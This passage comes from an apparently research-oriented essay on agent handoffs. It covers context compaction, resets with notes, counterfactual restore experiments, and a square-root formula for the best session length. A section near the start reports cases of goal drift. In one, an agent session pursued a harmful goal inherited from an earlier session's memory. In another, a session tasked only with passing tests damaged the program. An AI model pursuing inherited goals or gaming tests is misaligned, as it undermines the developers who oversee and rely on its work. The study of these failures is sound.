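and the reset helps when this is smaller than *d*. Take invented values of 50% for *s* and 4% for *n*. If 20% of contexts have drifted, a reset lowers the chance of a wrong goal from 20% to about 13%. If only 2% have drifted, it raises the chance from 2% to about 5%. As models get better at holding a goal within a session, resets have less drift to remove, and the quality of the notes matters more.

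### Do short sessions keep goals short?

People who favour chains hope that a session with a limited task will not need a distant objective, and that any goals of its own will disappear with its context. There is some support for this. In Menon and colleagues' tests, most models drifted more after a 32-step temporary phase than after a 16-step one, so they inherited less from a shorter history. A break between sessions also lets a person restate the goal before the next one starts.

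A long job's objective has to be stored somewhere. In a chain of sessions, the progress file and feature list store it, so the chain can pursue it for a month even though no session lasts more than a few hours. The developer wants this if the objective is right, but a wrong objective can last just as long. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a session that acted on a harmful goal an earlier session had left in memory, even though its own task was unrelated. Training that rewards the whole chain could also give sessions a reason to consider more than their own part of the job.

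Limited tasks can also cause drift. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as a temporary subgoal replacing the overall goal. An agent assigned to verify results may reject good ones because it gives too much weight to being strict. Similarly, a session told only to make the tests pass could damage the program it is supposed to improve.

Human review of the notes is a limited safeguard, because a reviewer could approve a note that leads to unsafe actions. Liang and colleagues rated how far each note went beyond the user's request, and the ratings did not consistently predict how often the model later acted unsafely.

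The hope is more realistic if the goal and the notes come from different sources. People could keep the goal in a file that the agents can't edit, and each session could use its predecessor's note only for the state of the work. A line such as "the user prefers speed" would still mix the two, because it is worded as a fact but would guide the next session as a goal does. Resets limit how long a session can build on its own history, but a goal in a file lasts until someone removes it.

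## Measuring agent handoffs directly and choosing how often to hand off

That formula used made-up probabilities, but a developer could measure the real ones by experiment. Where such an experiment is possible, human evidence is a weak substitute for it. A patient has a given operation only once, so the HandiCAP investigators could compare groups of patients but never the same patient with and without a handover. Researchers who study agents can save a task at a given point, restore it repeatedly, and continue it differently each time. They can also plant an error or delete a safety rule, which no hospital could allow.

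### One moment, many continuations

In *RippleCP* (2026), a study of coding agents, saving an agent's files and visible context took about 4 seconds on average, and restoring them took about 10 seconds.

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* to measure the effect of single compactions. Their agents worked on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated applications. For each of 197 compactions, the researchers restored the applications and continued the task nine times from the full context and nine times from the summary. They switched off further compaction, so any difference between the two sets of runs had to come from that one summary or from chance.

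The summary lengthened the remaining work at 151 of the 197 points, but added more than five steps at only 12. It lowered the success rate at 47 points, and by more than 50 percentage points at 11. Some of the 47 drops are probably due to chance, because nine runs on each side of the comparison are too few to detect a small drop reliably. More than half of the 47 came from runs that had originally succeeded, and most compactions in the failed runs did no measurable harm. Judging the summaries by a run's final result would therefore often have misidentified the harmful ones.

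The delay starts in the first step after a compaction. An earlier study by Min, Wu and colleagues, *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), found that agents made about 11 more failed actions per 100 continuations in that step. The agents were also more likely to repeat calls they had already made.

Min and colleagues prove that the effects of single compactions add up:

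**success rate without compaction − success rate with compaction = expected sum of the drops at each compaction**

This works because the summary that ends one comparison starts the next, so the terms in between cancel. Researchers can therefore study a long run one compaction at a time. But they can observe the first term only if the whole job fits in the context window. For longer jobs, they can only compare one kind of handoff with another or follow the work until the window fills.

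### Checking that the copy is a copy

A restored task can look identical to the original and still behave differently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random. A fixed program, rather than a model, chose the actions. Copies restored from the same save always behaved the same way, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when the failure rate was 20%.

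The save had left out the position in the random-number stream that decided which calls failed. Once the researchers included it, all 24 states matched. The final scores had never differed, so checking only the scores would have missed the fault. Nobody has tested whether such small differences change what a model does. The safe check is to compare a restored, unedited run with the original, because two restored runs can match each other while sharing the same fault.

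*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) describes a stricter method. Software replays the recorded actions and discards the whole run if any tool's output differs from the record, apart from details such as timestamps. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it probably excludes tasks with the least predictable environments, where handoffs may be hardest.

### The ideal experiment

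An experiment that separated the parts of the bundle would go roughly like this:

1. Choose long tasks in which some of what matters is not in the files, such as standing rules and decisions the user made in conversation. Plant a few errors in the early work.
2. Run one model on each task and save it at points fixed in advance, for example after every 100,000 tokens. Use only saves that leave plenty of room in the window, or the run without a handoff can't continue.
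3. Restore each save without changes and check it against the original run.
4. Continue from each save under the five conditions below, many times each.
5. Compare success, tokens, rule violations and errors caught.

| Condition | What the next worker has | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| No handoff | Its own full context | The baseline |
| Compaction | A summary and the last few turns | Against no handoff, the net cost of compaction |
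| Reset with note | The files and a handoff note | Against no handoff, the net cost of a reset |
| Reset with full log | The files and the log, presented as earlier work | Against no handoff, the effect of a fresh start when little information is lost |
| Different model | The files and the same note | Against the reset with note, the effect of changing the model |

The last comparison needs care because a stronger model would do better with or without a handoff. Running the exchange in both directions largely removes that difference.

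Token counts should include the tokens used to write the note. Rule violations are informative only if the later part of the task gives the agent a reason to break a rule. The researchers would also count how many planted errors the agent in each arm finds. The number found after a reset minus the number found when the predecessor carries on is a direct measure of the fresh-eyes check, which hospitals have had to estimate from incident reports.

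To detect a fall in success from 60% to 50%, the experiment would need about 400 continuations per condition. These should come from many saves, because continuations from the same save share its peculiarities. Measuring rare events takes far more continuations. To show with 95% confidence that agents break a rule in fewer than one continuation in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 continuations with no violations.

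This is affordable on short tasks. Runs with a handoff in *The Handoff Tax* cost between $0.27 and $1.61 on average, depending on the models and the type of handoff, so 400 continuations in each of five conditions would cost at most a few thousand dollars. If each of those 2,000 runs cost $124, as Anthropic's music program did, the total would be about $250,000. Cost is probably why most of the careful experiments use tasks that fit comfortably in one context window, although chains exist for tasks that don't.

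### What existing studies leave out

KC and Budathoki compared files, notes and logs from the same frozen repository, but did not test what happened when the predecessor agent continued working. Min and colleagues tested an uninterrupted agent, but compared it only with compaction.

*The Handoff Tax* studies model changes on a much larger scale, with 58,000 runs on coding tasks. Either a cheap model started the task and a stronger one took over, or the reverse. The table gives the share of tasks solved. The single-model figures differ between rows because each row includes only the tasks that lasted long enough for a handoff.

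| Handoff | Cheap model alone | Strong model alone | With full log | With predecessor's summary | With files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | 60.7% | 79.2% | 69.2% | 71.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol | 58.7% | 83.7% | 67.5% | 68.8% | 79.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | 54.6% | 75.8% | 65.6% | 66.8% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna | 63.6% | 85.8% | 81.0% | 79.8% | 75.4% |

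The cheap models did better with the strong model's log, but the strong models did better without the cheap model's log. A model evidently picks up wrong turns as well as useful findings from a log, and the balance depends on which model wrote it. For the Claude pair, discarding the work and starting again with Opus solved more tasks than continuing from the log, and cost less ($0.90 compared with $1.61, including the abandoned work). But no model in the study handed over to another session of itself, so the results can't show whether the harm or the benefit would be larger in a chain of equally capable sessions.

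Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, had six models continue 739 synthetic tasks that GPT-5 had begun. The models received the last few turns, a structured note of the same length, or the full history. All six had their best average score with the full history. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 45% of tasks with the recent turns, 52% with the note and 58% with the full history. Some requirements concerned earlier commitments and finished operations, so the scores partly reflect whether the successor respected them. GPT-5 was not one of the six, but the researchers also had it continue from its own history for reference.

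| Study | No handoff | Compaction | Reset with note | Reset with full log | Different model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KC and Budathoki | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Min and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| *The Handoff Tax* | In separate runs | No | Only between models | Only between models | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5 only | No | Only between models | Only between models | Yes |

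None of the four compares how one model continues from the same point without a handoff, with a note, and with its own log. A developer would need that comparison before replacing a long session with a chain of sessions. They also don't count how many of the predecessor's errors the successor catches.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp's ChainSWE benchmark, in which agents fix a series of bugs in one repository, comes closer to isolating the effect of inherited errors. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each one started from a correct repository, and 36.5% when they had to build on their earlier fixes. However, this compares inherited work with perfect work and doesn't include an agent that carried on without a handoff.

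### How far the results carry

Most of these benchmarks keep the state of the work outside the context window, which Salle and colleagues argue makes compaction look harmless. In the earlier AppWorld study, the harness sometimes deleted the oldest turns without writing a summary. With 4,000 to 16,000 tokens of context, agents did at least as well this way as with summaries, presumably because they could look up most facts again. Summaries helped only with the smallest budget, where they raised success from 42% to 73%. Those budgets are tiny compared with a real session.

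*The Handoff Tax* shows that how much quality a handoff recovers depends on the task. When Opus took over coding work from Haiku with the full log, it recovered 47% of the quality gap between the two models. With the same models, it recovered 86% in conversations where the user revealed the requirements one at a time, because Opus was the first model to see the complete request.

The samples are smaller than the run counts suggest. Salle and colleagues used three papers from PaperBench and, for their scores, two programs from ProgramBench. *The Handoff Tax* ran every task only once per condition. Each study also used one harness for its main coding or compaction tests, so a good result may be due to the harness as much as to the model. *CTXAgent* (2026) partly addresses this by running the same model in four harnesses on identical sessions, though its comparison concerns cost.

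Agent results also go out of date, as Anthropic found when a new model made its context resets unnecessary. A developer can keep the saved tasks and rerun them on each new model, which hospitals can't do with patients. But the old saves contain the old model's work, so to learn how a new model handles its own handoffs, the developer has to rerun the first half of the tasks too.

### How many handoffs a real project contains

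Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that worked in parallel for two weeks to build the compiler, using nearly 2,000 sessions at a cost of just under $20,000. That is about 125 sessions per agent, or nine a day, at about $10 each. If the agents worked around the clock, a session lasted less than three hours on average.

Every session began in a fresh container with no context, and Carlini found that agents spent significant time orienting themselves, especially on large projects. The agents kept progress files for each other and shared one repository, so each session inherited work from all 16 agents rather than from a single predecessor. The harness started a new session when an agent finished a task, so many handoffs came at natural breaks.

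Towards the end, new features often broke existing ones. Carlini added automatic tests that every change had to pass, but the problem returned as the compiler approached the limit of what the model could do. Handoffs may have contributed by leaving sessions without the reasons behind earlier code, but nobody built the same compiler without handoffs, so it is impossible to say how much.

At this scale, rare losses matter. Suppose one handoff in a thousand permanently loses something important. An experiment with 100 handoffs would have a 90% chance of containing no such loss. A project with 2,000 handoffs would have two on average, and only a 14% chance of having none. The risk is lower in smaller projects, but even 90 handoffs, as in the last two months of the eight-month research project, would bring a 9% chance of at least one.

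### How long a session should be

A developer can reduce the number of handoffs by making each session longer, but a long context is inefficient. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) describes this tradeoff qualitatively. Compacting early keeps the context small, but the agent has to stop more often while the model writes a summary, and each summary may lose information. Compacting late makes every step slower. A simple model can quantify the tradeoff.

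Let *L* be the work done in one session, in tokens. Let *h* be the number of tokens a handoff uses, including those for writing the note, reading it and repeating any lost work. The handoff adds *h*/*L* tokens per token of work.

Suppose also that waste grows in proportion to the context. When the context holds *x* tokens, the next token of work brings *a* × *x* tokens of waste. This rises from zero at the start of the session to *a* × *L* at the end, so it averages *a* × *L*/2. Altogether,

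**additional cost per token of work = h / L + a × L / 2**

Longer sessions reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where its slope, −*h*/*L*² + *a*/2, is zero, which gives

**best session length = √(2h / a)**

If the answer is longer than the context window, the best choice is the longest session that fits, leaving room for the note.

With illustrative values of 50,000 tokens for *h* and 1.25 per million for *a*, the best session length is about 283,000 tokens. The table shows the overheads as a percentage of the work itself, and the number of sessions in a 6-million-token job.

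| Work per session | Handoffs | Waste from long context | Total | Sessions in the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50.0% | 6.3% | 56.3% | 60 |
| 200,000 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 30 |
| 283,000 | 17.7% | 17.7% | 35.4% | 21 |
| 400,000 | 12.5% | 25.0% | 37.5% | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.0% | 62.5% | 67.5% | 6 |

If a new model halves the waste, the best session length rises to 400,000 tokens. If better notes halve the overhead of a handoff, it falls to 200,000. Either improvement reduces the lowest possible total overhead from 35% to 25%. Better models won't necessarily eliminate chains, because they may also write better notes, which favor shorter sessions.

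The total stays within about 6% of its minimum for any length from 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, so a rough estimate of *h* and *a* is good enough, and the agent can wait for a sensible moment to stop.

### Where the two numbers come from

The waste rate *a* depends on what the developer is trying to save. According to *CTXAgent*, the largest cost of a long session comes from the earlier text that the harness resends with every request. If each turn adds *s* tokens, and the provider charges a fraction *c* of the normal price for text it has already processed, rereading alone makes *a* equal to *c*/*s*. At 5,000 tokens per turn and a tenth of the normal price, *a* is 20 per million, 16 times the illustrative rate, and the best session length falls to about 71,000 tokens. For a developer who mainly cares about the bill, sessions should therefore be much shorter than the first example suggests.

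A developer who cares more about accuracy may choose differently. In Salle and colleagues' tests, the compaction threshold barely affected the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Perhaps a longer context did these models little harm over the range tested, or perhaps the harm roughly offset the benefit of fewer compactions.

No study has measured *h* properly, because none has made the necessary comparison with an agent that carries on without a handoff. KC and Budathoki's figures show how much *h* can vary. A Qwen successor given only the files read about a million more tokens, including rereading, than one given a summary. At a tenth of the normal price, those extra tokens cost as much as about 100,000 full-price tokens, or twice the whole handoff cost in the example.

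### An older formula for computer crashes

The same square root appears in a formula that John W. Young published in 1974 for computers that sometimes crash. Saving the state of a program takes time, but a crash destroys all the work since the last save. If a save takes time *C* and crashes come on average every *M*,

**best time between saves = √(2 × C × M)**

A crash destroys half an interval's work on average, and this loss corresponds to the waste from a long context. Young's *M* corresponds to 1/*a*, which is 800,000 tokens in the example. With the 4.4-second saves in *RippleCP* and one crash every ten hours, the agent's harness should save about every nine minutes. Restore time doesn't affect this interval, because the harness restores once per crash however often it saves.

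The comparison does not fully hold because a handoff throws away most of the context, while a complete save preserves everything and lets the program carry on as if nothing had happened. Saving too often therefore only wastes time, but handing off too often can also make the result worse.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes every handoff does equal harm. In Min and colleagues' experiment, most compactions added a few steps and a few ruined the run, so an average *h* describes hardly any of them. Timing explains some of the variation. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) gives an example in which compaction at a fixed interval interrupted an agent mid-reasoning and erased four facts it had already verified.

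The loss from each handoff may also grow with the length of the session, since there is more to summarise, and waste may rise suddenly rather than steadily. If newcomers catch many errors, that benefit should be subtracted from *h*. If the benefit exceeded all the losses, the formula would have no sensible answer, and the developer would do better to add a separate reviewer than to keep interrupting the work.

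The most serious omission is the loss of standing rules. Repeated work uses extra tokens once, but a lost rule can stay lost for the rest of the chain, and breaking it may do harm beyond wasted tokens. The table shows exactly the same total token use for sessions of 200,000 and 400,000 tokens. Suppose a rule has a 99% chance of surviving each handoff. In the 6-million-token job, it has a 75% chance of reaching the last session with the shorter sessions, which need 29 handoffs, and an 87% chance with the longer ones, which need 14. A developer who leaves rules in the conversation should therefore choose longer sessions than the formula recommends. This reason for longer sessions largely disappears if the harness reloads the rules from a file at the start of every session.
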